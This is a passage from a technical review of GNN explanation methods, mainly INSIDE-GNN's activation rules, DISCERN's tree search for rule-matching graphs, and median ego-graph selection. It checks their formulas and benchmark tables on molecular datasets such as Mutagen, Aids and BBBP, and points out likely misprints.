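MCTS took half as long as exhaustive search on Mutagen but longer on Aids, where the last layer caused the delay. The absolute times call for caution because the INSIDE-GNN paper reports different times for exhaustive search on the same model of processor (11 h 39 min on Mutagen and 3 minutes on BA-2motifs). Implementation differences therefore seem to affect the running time more than the choice between exhaustive search and MCTS. Only beam search is faster than exhaustive search in both sets of times on the three molecular datasets.

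On those datasets, exhaustive search found rules with the highest total interest, followed by MCTS and then beam search. But for one layer and class of BA-2motifs, MCTS did better than exhaustive search. Its first two rules scored 674 and 433, compared with 700 and 261 for exhaustive search. This can happen because each rule changes the background model, so taking the best rule first can lower the score of the second.

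For masks, the loss is harder to find. Kamal and colleagues built each mask from the matching nodes and their neighbours:

| Dataset and search | Fidelity+ | Fidelity− | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagen, exhaustive | 0.499 | 0.305 | 0.962 |
| Mutagen, MCTS | 0.526 | 0.344 | 0.939 |
| Mutagen, beam | 0.514 | 0.309 | 0.938 |
| BBBP, exhaustive | 0.312 | 0.420 | 0.916 |
| BBBP, MCTS | 0.624 | 0.131 | 0.265 |
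| BBBP, beam | 0.522 | 0.170 | 0.452 |
| Aids, exhaustive | 0.179 | 0.767 | 0.884 |
| Aids, MCTS | 0.178 | 0.767 | 0.877 |
| Aids, beam | 0.792 | 0.074 | 0.270 |

The large improvements on BBBP and Aids come with masks that cover 55% to 74% of the graph, so they don't indicate better rules. On Mutagen, the three searches produced masks of similar size and quality, but beam search took under 20 minutes and the exhaustive search took almost three days. Anyone who only needs masks for a dataset like Mutagen therefore has little reason to run the exhaustive search. The Mutagen result also suggests that a rule's interest score is a weak guide to the quality of its mask.

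Kamal and colleagues also tried approximate searches for rules that require certain components to stay silent. Such rules can be more precise, but MCTS became too slow to finish on Mutagen, and total interest improved only on BA-2motifs and, compared with the other approximate searches, on Aids. They consider the experiments too preliminary to decide whether silent components are worth including.

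### What the activation matrix leaves out

Binarising the embeddings can hide a feature. A component might be above zero at every atom but ten times larger at nitro groups, and the later layers could rely entirely on that difference. This component is a column of ones in the activation matrix. The background model gives each of those ones a probability of 1, so the component adds nothing to the information content of any rule, and the method can't find the feature.

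The independence assumption inflates the scores of neurons that tend to fire together. In the worked example, the background model gives the two components a joint probability of $0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.02$. If the first component fires only where the second does, the true joint probability is 0.1, and using it would lower the score from 80 to about 47. This inflation is partly intended, because the method is meant to find unexpected combinations of neurons. But neurons in the same layer receive the same inputs, so some overlap is unsurprising, and the score doesn't distinguish this overlap from a combination that the network learned for the task.

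INSIDE-GNN also mines each layer separately. A nitro group that activates neurons in all three layers can therefore appear in each layer's list of rules, and the rules don't show how one layer's pattern contributes to the next. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues propose adding the rules of earlier layers to the background model. That would reduce the repetition, but tracing how the network builds a pattern would still require following the weights between layers or silencing neurons in earlier layers.

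## DISCERN: building an ego-graph that matches an activation rule

DISCERN builds a new graph for each rule and runs the network on every completed candidate to check whether it activates the rule's components. INSIDE-GNN, by contrast, describes its rules with subgraphs that it never passes through the network. Veyrin-Forrer, Kamal and colleagues presented the first version of DISCERN in January 2022, in *Qu’est-ce que mon GNN capture vraiment ?*. A conference paper in English and a longer journal paper followed the same year. Comparing the three versions helps clarify several points that the journal paper leaves unclear.

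### Growing a graph edge by edge

The search starts from a single node, which remains the centre of the graph. There is one possible start for each node label. The journal version uses only labels that occur on at least 100 nodes of the dataset, which leaves 10 of the 14 elements for Mutagen. Each step adds one edge, either between two existing nodes or from an existing node to a new node with one of the labels. A graph of five atoms with ten available elements has up to 5 × (5 + 10) = 75 possible next steps.

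These partial graphs form a search tree in which each child has one more edge than its parent. DISCERN explores the tree with Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS). One iteration goes as follows:

1. Start at the root and keep moving to the child with the highest UCB1 value (defined below) until reaching a partial graph without children.
2. If the search has visited this partial graph before, create one child for every valid edge and move to the first child.
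3. Complete the graph by adding valid edges at random until a stopping condition holds.
4. Run the GNN on the completed graph and compute its score.
5. Add the score to the total of every partial graph on the path back to the root, and increase their visit counts by one.

After 5,000 iterations, DISCERN returns the best completed graph it has seen. (The printed pseudocode pairs each score with the graph from one edge earlier, which is probably a slip.)

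The validity conditions make the graph grow outwards. Let $r$ be the distance from the centre to the farthest node of the current graph.

- An edge must not shorten any node's distance to the centre.
- An edge between two existing nodes needs one endpoint at distance $r$ and the other at distance $r$ or $r-1$.
- A new node can attach only to a node at distance $r$ or $r-1$.

Once an atom sits two steps from the centre, the centre can't gain any more neighbours. This makes the tree narrower, reduces the number of different routes to the same graph, and keeps the scores within a branch more alike. (The text of the journal paper would also allow an edge between two nodes at distance $r-1$, but its figure rules this out.)

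Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues justify the conditions by saying that a valid edge leaves the embedding at layer $r-1$ unchanged. This is only approximately true in a graph convolutional network, because the embedding also depends on the degrees of nodes at distance $r-1$, which a valid edge can change.

A random completion stops when the graph has a diameter greater than the layer number $\ell$, more than 10 edges, or more than 6 nodes. "Diameter" presumably means the distance from the centre to the farthest node. If it had its usual meaning, the largest distance between any two nodes, a search at layer 1 could not build even graph A, because its two outer atoms are two steps apart.

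The limit of six nodes has larger consequences, because DISCERN can build only fragments of the structures that a third-layer rule may respond to, however long it searches. In the third layer, the embedding of a carbon in benzene depends on 11 atoms (all six carbons and five of the hydrogens). An aromatic amine needs at least nine atoms (a ring of six carbons, a nitrogen and two hydrogens).

### Choosing which branch to extend

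The search has to return to branches with good scores while still trying branches it has hardly visited. UCB1 is a standard formula for this balance:

$$\mathrm{UCB1}(t) = \frac{M_t}{n_t} + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(t)}{n_t}}$$

Here $M_t$ is the total score of the completions made so far below the partial graph $t$, $n_t$ is the number of those completions, and $N(t)$ is the number of visits to the parent of $t$. The first term is the average score of the branch, and the second is a bonus that shrinks as the branch is visited more. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues set $c$ to 0.5. A much larger value would make the search almost random, and a much smaller one could keep it in the first good branch it finds.

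Suppose a parent has 10 visits. One child has a total score of 6 over 4 visits, so its average is 1.5, its bonus is 0.38 and its UCB1 value is 1.88. Another child has a score of 1.2 from a single visit. Its average is lower, but its bonus of 0.76 raises its UCB1 value to 1.96, so the search explores it next. If the new completion scores 1.0, the second child's value drops to 1.65, the first child's rises to 1.89, and the search returns to the first.

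The constant suits scores that differ by about one. With 5,000 iterations, the bonus cannot exceed $0.5\sqrt{\ln 5000} \approx 1.46$. One of DISCERN's measures, cross-entropy, can differ by tens between two graphs, and the bonus then has almost no influence. UCB1 also ranks branches by the average score of their completions, although DISCERN needs only one excellent graph. A branch with one perfect graph among many poor ones can therefore rank below a branch whose graphs are all mediocre.

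### Three measures of closeness

To compare an embedding with a rule, DISCERN first limits every component to the range from 0 to 1. The central carbon of graph A has the embedding (1.15, 0.33, 0), which becomes (1, 0.33, 0). Let $\epsilon_k$ be the limited components, and let $a_k$ be 1 for components in the rule and 0 for the others. The first two measures are

$$\text{Cosine} = \frac{\sum_k a_k \epsilon_k}{\sqrt{\sum_k a_k^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_k \epsilon_k^2}}, \qquad \text{Cross-entropy} = \sum_k a_k \ln \epsilon_k$$

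Cosine is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction. Cross-entropy is at most 0 and reaches 0 when every component in the rule is at least 1.

Graph B shows the difference. It is a carbon with two carbon neighbours that are not bonded to each other. With the same weights as for graph A, its central carbon has the embedding (1.15, 1.15, 0), which becomes (1, 1, 0).

| Target | Graph | Cosine | Cross-entropy |
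|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0) | A | 0.89 | −1.10 |
| (1, 1, 0) | B | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 0, 0) | A | 0.95 | 0 |
| (1, 0, 0) | B | 0.71 | 0 |

For the target (1, 1, 0), graph B scores better on both measures. For (1, 0, 0), graph A scores better on cosine, because the second component of graph B is fully active but isn't part of the target. Cross-entropy gives both graphs the best possible value. It ignores surplus activation because it contains only half of the usual binary cross-entropy formula. The missing half, the sum of $(1-a_k)\ln(1-\epsilon_k)$, would penalise components outside the rule. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues write that their measures penalise such components, but this isn't true of cross-entropy.

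Ignoring them may still be right. If a rule leaves all other components free, as INSIDE-GNN's search assumes, graph B satisfies the rule (1, 0, 0) as well as graph A does, and cosine penalizes activation that the rule allows. If the rule describes a complete activation pattern, cosine is the better measure.

Cross-entropy has a different problem with components that should fire but don't. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a graph that misses one component would score the same as a graph that misses ten, and the search couldn't use the score to choose between them. A single such completion would also make the average of its branch minus infinity, however well later completions scored. The published cross-entropy scores are all finite, including one of −80 for a competing method, so the program must replace zero with a small positive number. With $10^{-10}$, for example, each missed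 component would lower the score by about 23 points.

The third measure, relative cross-entropy, subtracts the best cross-entropy that the same embedding achieves on any other rule:

$$\text{Relative cross-entropy} = \text{Cross-entropy}(\epsilon, a) - \max_{r}\ \text{Cross-entropy}(\epsilon, r)$$

If the only rules are (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0) and the target is (1, 0, 0), graph A scores 0 − (−1.10) = 1.10 and graph B scores 0. Surplus activation now counts against a graph, but only if it triggers another rule. No graph can score above zero for a target that contains a shorter rule, since any embedding that satisfies the longer rule also satisfies the shorter one. The French version has a plus sign instead of the minus, which would reward graphs for triggering a second rule and contradicts the explanation next to the formula.

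### Keeping the graph close to the data

DISCERN adds a realism score to the measure of closeness, based on two statistics of the dataset. $P_{i,j}$ is the probability that an edge joins labels $i$ and $j$, and $D_{k|i}$ is an adjusted probability that a node with label $i$ has degree $k$. For a graph with edges $E$, nodes $V$, labels $L(v)$ and degrees $d_v$,

$$\text{Realism} = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{(u,v)\in E} \ln P_{L(u),L(v)} + \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{v\in V} \ln D_{d_v|L(v)}$$

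The adjustment is necessary because DISCERN builds fragments, and atoms at the edge of a fragment have fewer bonds than they would have in a complete molecule. It adds part of the probability of all higher degrees to each degree:

$$d_{k|i} = P_{\deg}(k\,|\,i) + \frac{1}{2^k}\sum_{x>k} P_{\deg}(x\,|\,i)$$

and then divides by the total so that the values sum to 1. Suppose carbon atoms have two, three or four bonds with probabilities 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. A carbon with one bond never occurs in this dataset, but its adjusted probability is 0.29. The values for two, three and four bonds are 0.28, 0.20 and 0.23, so the formula hardly distinguishes an unfinished carbon from a complete one.

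The edge term favours common bonds even when the neurons detect a rare group. If 40% of the bonds in a dataset join two carbons and 2% join nitrogen and oxygen, a carbon-carbon bond contributes −0.92 to the average and a nitrogen-oxygen bond contributes −3.91. A nitro group would then count as less realistic than a plain carbon chain. The score also covers only single atoms and pairs, so it can't rule out an impossible ring. Kamal and colleagues avoid these problems by taking the graph from real examples that support the rule.

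How strongly DISCERN weighs realism is unclear. The journal paper gives the total score as

$$\text{Score} = \beta\, m + (1-\beta)\,\text{Realism}$$

where $m$ is one of the three measures and $\beta$ is 0.5. A higher $\beta$ should therefore produce less realistic graphs. But Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues report the opposite trend. They measured how much of each generated graph also occurs in some graph of the dataset, and this share rose with $\beta$. The French version has the same trend but a different formula, $m + \beta \times \text{Realism}$ with $\beta = 1$, and there the trend makes sense. The journal formula is therefore probably a misprint, or the curves come from the earlier version.

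With the default settings, the confusion hardly matters because both formulas weight the two terms equally and rank all graphs the same way. The only difference is that the journal formula halves the scores, which doubles the UCB1 bonus relative to them.

The printed scores also exceed what either formula allows, and this inconsistency is harder to resolve. Realism and cross-entropy can't exceed 0 and cosine can't exceed 1, so under either formula a score is at most 1 with cosine and at most 0 with cross-entropy. Yet all three versions of the paper print scores of 1.6 with cosine and 1.84 with cross-entropy for two graphs built for the same rule, although the journal formula should have halved these values. The program seems to compute something that none of the versions describes, so readers can't work out from the formulas how much realism it gives up for a closer match.

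### Distance to the rule

The experiments in the journal paper use the six datasets and three-layer networks from which INSIDE-GNN mined its rules, with 20 components per layer. DISCERN takes 20 to 50 seconds per rule for 5,000 iterations, and longer for deeper layers. Explaining a network with 60 rules therefore takes 20 to 50 minutes, while mining the rules takes hours.

Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues compare DISCERN with three other ways to find a graph for a rule. Random completes 250 graphs at random. XGNN++ adapts XGNN, which trains a second network to generate graphs for a class. It uses DISCERN's measures as the goal and has a limit of 5,000 runs of the GNN. DISC-GSPAN is the subgraph mining from INSIDE-GNN, which can't handle the two datasets with few or no labels. The table gives the average Euclidean distance between the embedding and the rule's vector of ones and zeros, where lower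 is better. For XGNN++, it gives the best result among the three measures.

| Method | DD | Proteins | BA-2motifs | Aids | BBBP | Mutagen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.18 | 5.32 | 6.59 | 4.12 | 4.34 | 4.63 |
| XGNN++, best measure | 4.09 | 5.15 | 5.58 | 3.97 | 4.15 | 4.46 |
| DISC-GSPAN | 3.52 | – | – | 3.62 | 3.47 | 3.90 |
| DISCERN, cosine | 3.11 | 4.42 | 4.61 | 3.18 | 3.15 | 3.47 |
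| DISCERN, cross-entropy | 3.16 | 4.54 | 4.64 | 3.47 | 3.45 | 3.76 |
| DISCERN, relative cross-entropy | 3.34 | 4.55 | 4.59 | 3.47 | 3.48 | 3.75 |

DISCERN with cosine has the lowest distance on every dataset except BA-2motifs, where DISCERN with relative cross-entropy is slightly better. The cosine version beats the best other method by about 12% on average. DISC-GSPAN is the strongest competitor, even though it never runs the network on its subgraphs. On BBBP, its distance is 0.01 lower than that of DISCERN with relative cross-entropy, which contradicts the paper's claim that DISCERN wins with every measure.

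The table doesn't show that the tree search is responsible for DISCERN's advantage. Random had 250 attempts and DISCERN had 5,000, so some of the gap between them comes from the number of attempts. Both should have had 5,000. XGNN++ had the larger budget but barely beats 250 random graphs on most datasets, which suggests that its generator learned little. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues also plot the best value found so far against the number of iterations, and conclude from the flattening curves that DISCERN learns which parts of the search space are promising. But a running maximum can only rise or stay level, so random search would produce a similar curve.

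The distances are surprisingly large. On BA-2motifs, DISCERN's average is about 4.6, which is larger than the distance for a graph that activates no component at all. Such a graph has a distance of $\sqrt{|A|}$ from a rule with $|A|$ components, and with 20 components per layer, this can't exceed $\sqrt{20} \approx 4.47$.

The likely reason is that the distance uses the original embeddings rather than the ones limited to the range from 0 to 1, since two vectors within that range can't be more than 4.47 apart either. For the rule (1, 1, 0), an embedding of (3, 3, 0) has a perfect cosine and cross-entropy, but its distance from the rule is 2.83, twice that of an embedding of zeros. The distances in the table therefore depend on both whether the right components fire and how far their values are from 1, although only the first is part of the rule.

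The conference paper reports somewhat different figures for three of the datasets. Random has a distance of 4.60 on Aids and 4.13 on Mutagen, nearly the reverse of the journal's 4.12 and 4.63, so the columns may be swapped in one of the papers. DISC-GSPAN should be stable because it is exhaustive, but its distance on Mutagen changes from 4.17 to 3.90, which is more than half its gap to DISCERN with cosine in the journal paper. DISCERN with cosine has the lowest distance on all three datasets in both papers, so the ranking is more credible than the exact margins.

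### Generated graphs and real ego-graphs

Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues compared DISCERN's generated graphs with real ego-graphs that activate the same rule. They divided DISCERN's score by the best score in a sample of these ego-graphs. With cosine, the average ratio is between 1.28 and 1.78, depending on the dataset. With relative cross-entropy, it is above 1 only for Mutagen (1.06), so on the other five datasets the best sampled ego-graph did at least about as well as DISCERN's graph.

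Ratios for plain cross-entropy, such as 1.13 on Mutagen, have no clear meaning. Since cross-entropy is never positive, a better graph should have a ratio below 1. For example, a score of −1 is better than −2, and −1 divided by −2 is 0.5. The program must have shifted the scores to positive values, so the ratio depends on the shift. If the two scores are 0 and −12, adding 100 gives a ratio of 1.14 and adding 200 gives 1.06. The same table reports that DISCERN beats typical random nodes by factors in the billions, which can happen only if the program divides by scores that are almost zero. The paper's conclusion calls the graphs' quality statistically significant, but the table contains no significance test.

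Even a valid ratio above 1 would be ambiguous. It would mean the generated graph fits the rule's vector better than real examples do, partly because real atoms tend to activate other components too. Such a graph may isolate the feature that the neurons detect, or it may contain a combination of atoms that never occurs. In a second comparison, graphs found with the two forms of cross-entropy had embeddings closer to those of real supporting nodes than graphs found with cosine did. So cosine is best for matching the rule's vector, but cross-entropy is better for resembling a real atom that follows the rule. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues slightly prefer cross-entropy but don't consider the differences significant.

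They also compared the graphs themselves by edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one graph into another. The distances below are from real ego-graphs that support a rule, relative to the size of those ego-graphs.

| Compared with | Aids | BBBP | Mutagen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ego-graphs of random nodes | 0.526 | 0.400 | 0.419 |
| DISCERN, cosine | 0.747 | 0.694 | 0.696 |
| DISCERN, cross-entropy | 0.725 | 0.645 | 0.654 |
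| DISCERN, relative cross-entropy | 0.724 | 0.636 | 0.643 |

The ego-graph of an arbitrary atom resembles the supporting ego-graphs more than any of DISCERN's graphs do. The paper doesn't comment on this, but the six-node limit probably explains part of it, since turning a large ego-graph into a small one takes many deletions. A small fragment can still contain the decisive group, but it isn't a typical example of where the rule fires.

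### Two rules for mutagenicity

The papers show the graphs generated for two Mutagen rules strongly associated with the class "mutagenic". For the first rule, DISCERN and DISC-GSPAN both found parts of a bay region or K-region of fused carbon rings. XGNN++ returned either an unrealistic graph or a single carbon atom, depending on the measure.

With both forms of cross-entropy, DISCERN's graph for this rule contains a hydrogen with two bonds, which ordinary chemistry doesn't allow. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues point out that copying the hydrogen and attaching the copy to the second carbon repairs the graph and keeps its representation similar. The representation stays similar because a hydrogen shared by two carbons appears once under each of them in the computation tree, so the network receives almost the same information from both graphs, apart from the hydrogen's degree. A search that relies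 on the network's embedding therefore has little basis for choosing the chemically possible molecule.

The realism score should have prevented this graph. If every hydrogen in the data has one bond, the adjusted probability of two bonds is zero and its logarithm is minus infinity. Either a few molecules in the dataset contain a hydrogen with two bonds, or the program replaces the zero here too. A finite penalty would also explain why the problem appears with cross-entropy and not with cosine. If cross-entropy penalizes each silent component by about 23 points, the gain from activating one more can easily outweigh the penalty for an impossible atom, whereas cosine can improve by at most 1.

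For the second rule, the three measures led to three different graphs:

- With cross-entropy, DISCERN built part of an amine group, a nitrogen with two hydrogens. DISC-GSPAN found the same group.
- With relative cross-entropy, it built ammonia, a nitrogen with three hydrogens.
- With cosine, it built what the papers call a vinylidene group, two carbons of which one carries two hydrogens.

Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues describe all three as known to be toxic. This is weaker evidence for the method than it seems, because the graphs have no bond types and so cannot show the double bond of a vinylidene group. The same graph fits a CH₂ unit in an ordinary hydrocarbon chain, which many harmless molecules contain. Ammonia is also an odd description of part of a larger molecule, because a neutral nitrogen with three hydrogens has no bond left to attach to the rest. The amine group is the most convincing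 of the three, since two quite different methods found it. But someone who saw only the cosine result would have concluded that the rule detects a carbon group, not a nitrogen group.

### Using the graphs as masks

DISCERN can also explain a single prediction. It searches the input graph for the generated graph of each rule that the input activates, and uses one of the matches as the mask. This takes about a second, compared with 8 to 30 milliseconds for AR(node), the node policy of INSIDE-GNN, and about 5 seconds for PGM-Explainer. A generated graph with an impossible hydrogen can't exactly match any part of a real molecule, and the papers don't explain what DISCERN does when no generated graph matches.

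The comparison also includes GraphSVX, which trains a simple substitute model on altered versions of the input and divides the prediction among nodes and features. The table shows DISCERN with cross-entropy.

| Score | Method | DD | Proteins | BA-2motifs | Aids | BBBP | Mutagen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity+ | AR(node) | 0.490 | 0.359 | 0.342 | 0.175 | 0.362 | 0.582 |
| | DISCERN | 0.130 | 0.072 | 0.460 | 0.026 | 0.188 | 0.360 |
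| | GNNExplainer | 0.077 | 0.021 | 0.093 | 0.036 | 0.100 | 0.177 |
| | PGExplainer | 0.070 | 0.019 | 0.004 | 0.032 | 0.098 | 0.157 |
| | PGM-Explainer | 0.059 | 0.073 | 0.222 | 0.080 | 0.212 | 0.123 |
| | GraphSVX | 0.010 | 0.006 | 0.004 | 0.003 | 0.008 | 0.039 |
| Fidelity− | AR(node) | 0.133 | 0.160 | 0.000 | 0.767 | 0.374 | 0.237 |
| | DISCERN | 0.228 | 0.056 | 0.124 | 0.125 | 0.411 | 0.196 |
| | GNNExplainer | 0.075 | 0.021 | 0.223 | 0.036 | 0.099 | 0.140 |
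| | PGExplainer | 0.082 | 0.024 | 0.353 | 0.038 | 0.098 | 0.157 |
| | PGM-Explainer | 0.343 | 0.324 | 0.296 | 0.766 | 0.482 | 0.347 |
| | GraphSVX | 0.343 | 0.292 | 0.341 | 0.771 | 0.489 | 0.356 |
| Sparsity | AR(node) | 0.769 | 0.249 | 0.002 | 0.897 | 0.870 | 0.731 |
| | DISCERN | 0.977 | 0.645 | 0.674 | 0.721 | 0.623 | 0.742 |
| | GNNExplainer | 0.502 | 0.986 | 0.804 | 0.501 | 0.501 | 0.505 |
| | PGExplainer | 0.529 | 0.545 | 0.955 | 0.547 | 0.534 | 0.515 |
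| | PGM-Explainer | 0.976 | 0.957 | 0.746 | 0.862 | 0.973 | 0.900 |
| | GraphSVX | 0.965 | 0.991 | 0.943 | 0.988 | 0.940 | 0.931 |

Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues conclude that DISCERN's masks perform about as well as those of the established methods. The results on Mutagen support this conclusion best. Deleting DISCERN's mask, about a quarter of the molecule, lowers the probability by 0.360, twice as much as GNNExplainer achieves by deleting half. On DD, DISCERN, PGM-Explainer and GraphSVX mark similar shares of the graph, so their scores are directly comparable, and DISCERN has the highest Fidelity+ and the lowest Fidelity−. On BBBP, PGM-Explainer reaches a higher Fidelity+ with a mask of about 3% of the graph, while DISCERN marks 38%. On Aids, DISCERN's Fidelity+ is lower than every other method's except GraphSVX's.

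For each input, DISCERN picks from the activated rules the graph with the best trade-off between Fidelity+ and Fidelity−, the same two measures reported in the table. This gives it the same advantage over the competitors that INSIDE-GNN had. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues point out that DISCERN often has a better Fidelity− than AR(node). This would be likely even if the generated graphs were no better than the nodes, because DISCERN's selection takes Fidelity− into account, while INSIDE-GNN selected its masks for Fidelity+ alone.

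Two of the competitors, PGExplainer and GNNExplainer, also look unusually weak. On Mutagen, PGExplainer marks about half of the molecule, and its Fidelity+ and Fidelity− are both 0.157. Deleting the marked half therefore does as much damage as deleting the other half, as we would expect if the mask carried no information. The same is true of both methods on BBBP, and almost true on Aids and DD. GNNExplainer did better on Mutagen with five edges in the INSIDE-GNN experiments (0.226) than it does here with half the graph. Masks of equal size, as in those experiments, would have been a harder test for DISCERN.

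On BA-2motifs, AR(node) marks nearly the whole graph, so its perfect Fidelity− only shows that an almost complete graph gets the same prediction. Deleting what DISCERN marks removes about a third of the graph and lowers the probability by 0.460, while deleting AR(node)'s larger mask lowers it by 0.342. The network responds erratically to damaged graphs, so a smaller deletion can lower the probability more than a larger one, and DISCERN's larger drop is not good evidence that its mask is better.

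The choice of measure affects the masks less than the choice of method, with a few exceptions. On BBBP, Fidelity− is 0.411 with cross-entropy but 0.134 with relative cross-entropy. The journal table also gives relative cross-entropy a sparsity of 0.195 on Mutagen, compared with 0.74 for the other two measures. The 0.195 is probably a copying error, because it is also the Fidelity− in the same column, and a single graph of about six atoms can't cover 80% of an average molecule with 30 atoms.

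The conference paper's results on Mutagen are less favourable to DISCERN. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues report a Fidelity+ of 0.288 for DISCERN with cross-entropy, using a mask of about 25% of the molecule, and 0.260 for PGM-Explainer, using a mask of only 4%. In the journal paper, DISCERN's value rises to 0.360 and PGM-Explainer's falls to 0.123, while the values for GNNExplainer and PGExplainer are the same in both papers. Random sampling may explain some of the change. PGM-Explainer's score on this dataset is too unstable to show that DISCERN clearly beats it.

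### Limits that the papers acknowledge

Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues acknowledge several limits of DISCERN. It may generate unrealistic graphs, such as the one containing a hydrogen with two bonds. Its graphs also always have a definite structure, even if the neurons respond only to which atoms are present. If a rule fires for any atom near a nitrogen, DISCERN still has to put particular atoms in particular places, and a reader may mistake these details for part of the rule. The researchers propose a wildcard label that stands for any atom.

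Two further limits come from INSIDE-GNN. Rules from different layers can lead to several graphs for one feature, and a single rule is rarely enough to explain a prediction. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues propose studying how the network combines its features next.

This last limit is part of DISCERN's design. Once it has a rule from layer $\ell$, its search runs the network only up to that layer. If we replaced all the later weights with random numbers, the search would have the same target and scores, so it would find the same graphs. The search is connected to the class only through the mining step, which found that the rule's components tend to fire together in graphs that the network assigns to that class.

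## Choosing a representative ego-graph from the data

A graph taken from the data avoids faults like the hydrogen with two bonds in one of DISCERN's graphs. It is also easy to find one that activates a rule, since the rule's supporting molecules contain such ego-graphs by definition. But a rule can have thousands of them and a person can look at only a few, so the difficulty is choosing which to show.

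Kamal and colleagues take the ego-graphs that activate the rule and choose the median, the one with the smallest average distance to all the others. Unlike a mean, the median is always a real ego-graph from the set. They then remove atoms from it to bring it closer to the rule.

### Fused Gromov-Wasserstein distance

To find a median we need a distance between graphs that can differ in size and whose nodes have no fixed order. Kamal and colleagues use the fused Gromov-Wasserstein distance of Vayer, Chapel and colleagues (2018), in *Optimal Transport for structured data with application on graphs*. Each graph gets one unit of mass, usually spread equally over its nodes, and we look for the cheapest way to move the mass of one graph onto the nodes of the other. Moving mass to a node with a different label has a cost. So does moving two nodes that are close together onto two nodes that are far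 apart. The distance is the total cost of the cheapest plan:

$$\mathrm{FGW} = \min_{\pi}\sum_{i,j,k,l}\Big[(1-\alpha)\,d(a_i,b_j)^q + \alpha\,\big|C_1(i,k)-C_2(j,l)\big|^q\Big]\,\pi_{ij}\,\pi_{kl}$$

Here $\pi_{ij}$ is the mass that moves from node $i$ of the first graph to node $j$ of the second, and $d(a_i,b_j)$ is the distance between their labels. $C_1(i,k)$ is the distance between nodes $i$ and $k$ in the first graph, and $C_2$ is the same for the second graph. Kamal and colleagues use shortest-path length for both. Only the labels count when $\alpha = 0$, and only the structure counts when $\alpha = 1$.

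To see what $\alpha$ does, we can compare graph A, the three heavy atoms of ethylamine, with graph B, which has a carbon in place of the nitrogen, and with the triangle formed by adding a bond between A's outer atoms. Each atom has mass 1/3, the labels are one-hot vectors and $q$ is 2. Replacing the nitrogen gives a label term of 1/3 × 2 ≈ 0.67 and a structure term of 0. The extra bond shortens one path from 2 to 1, so the structure term is 2 × 1/3 × 1/3 ≈ 0.22, while the label term is 0.

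| Graph A compared with | Distance at α = 0.5 | Distance at α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Graph B (nitrogen replaced by carbon) | 0.33 | 0.07 |
| Triangle (one extra bond) | 0.11 | 0.20 |

Kamal and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.9, arguing that structure and labels are correlated in molecules. At that setting, closing the ring counts three times as much as replacing the nitrogen. This weighting is questionable for rules about mutagenicity, which may depend entirely on the nitrogen.

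The distance is zero only if the nodes of the two graphs match one to one, with the same labels and the same shortest paths. The computed distance can be higher than the true one, because the optimisation problem isn't convex and the solver of Vayer and colleagues is only guaranteed to reach a local stationary point.

The same distance defines a barycentre, a new graph with the smallest weighted sum of distances to a given set. Kamal and colleagues reject it because the user has to fix its number of nodes in advance, it may not be realistic, and it can't handle discrete labels. For example, if half the graphs have a carbon in some position and half have a nitrogen, the barycentre's best label there is (0.5, 0.5), which doesn't correspond to any element. The distance itself does work with discrete labels.

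### Sampling the supporting graphs

An exact median requires the distance between every pair of graphs. One Mutagen rule has 3,490 supporting ego-graphs, which makes about 6.1 million pairs. Kamal and colleagues approximate the median as follows:

1. Draw one graph at random and put it in a sample.
2. Compute its distance to all the other graphs.
3. Draw another graph, with a higher probability the further it is from the sample, and add it.
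4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a newly drawn graph is practically identical to one already in the sample (a distance below $10^{-10}$).
5. Return the median of the sample.

For this rule the procedure stopped after 1,239 graphs, about 35% of the set, and saved almost 60% of the computing time. The paper's formula for the number of distances can't be a correct measure of the work, because it counts the distances from the whole sample again at every step. For a sample of $q$ graphs out of $n$ it gives $\sum_{i=1}^{q}(n-i)\,i$, which is about two billion here. A program that stores the distances needs to compute only about 3.6 million.

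If the probability of drawing a graph is proportional to its distance from the sample, a copy of a sampled graph has distance zero and can't be drawn until the distinct graphs have run out, so the procedure in effect removes duplicates. This saves time, but it also ignores how often each graph occurs, which is part of what makes a graph typical. The true median of this set occurs nine times but counts only once in the sample.

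The true and approximate medians are 0.8 apart, which Kamal and colleagues consider large compared with the other distances in the set, although they suggest that the approximate median may represent the set better. Both graphs have three carbon chains joined at a central carbon, but only the true median contains a nitrogen atom. A chemist who wanted to know whether the rule detects an amine might therefore answer yes from the true median and no from the approximate one. For a second Mutagen rule, the approximation quickly reached the true median.

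Sampling saves more work when the set is large. For the 60 Aids rules, the procedure sampled less than 10% of the graphs in sets of more than 10,000, but nearly all of them in sets of fewer than 1,000.

### Pruning the median towards the rule

The median activates the rule but may contain irrelevant parts, such as a carbon chain that most organic molecules have. Kamal and colleagues therefore prune it greedily, using DISCERN's cosine measure. They try removing each node in turn, keep the smaller graph with the highest cosine, and repeat until no removal raises the cosine. Unlike DISC-GSPAN, this method doesn't compare the supporting graphs with non-supporting ones.

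For one Aids rule, pruning raised the cosine from 0.48 to 0.65 and left a ring of five atoms. Kamal and colleagues report the gain only for this rule, although they computed medians for all 60, so we know that the procedure can work but not how often it does. They don't give DISCERN's cosine for the same rule, or any fidelity scores for the pruned graphs. We also don't know whether the median is a better starting point than any other supporting graph. It would help to compare it with the supporting ego-graph that has the highest cosine, which is simpler to find because it takes one score per graph instead of one distance per pair.

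Pruning also loses part of the advantage of selecting an ego-graph from the data. The pruned graph is still a piece of a real molecule, but it may not be the complete ego-graph of any atom in the data. For example, for a rule from the third layer, a bare ring of five atoms could be a complete ego-graph only if it were an entire molecule. So the network may never have computed an embedding for such a graph during training.

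A higher cosine also doesn't guarantee that the graph still activates the rule. Suppose the rule is (1, 1, 0) and the median's embedding is (1, 0.1, 1), so their cosine is 0.55. If removing an atom changes the embedding to (1, 0, 0), the cosine rises to 0.71 even though the second component is no longer active. A check after each removal would prevent this, but the paper doesn't describe one.

### GCExplainer: clusters of nodes as concepts

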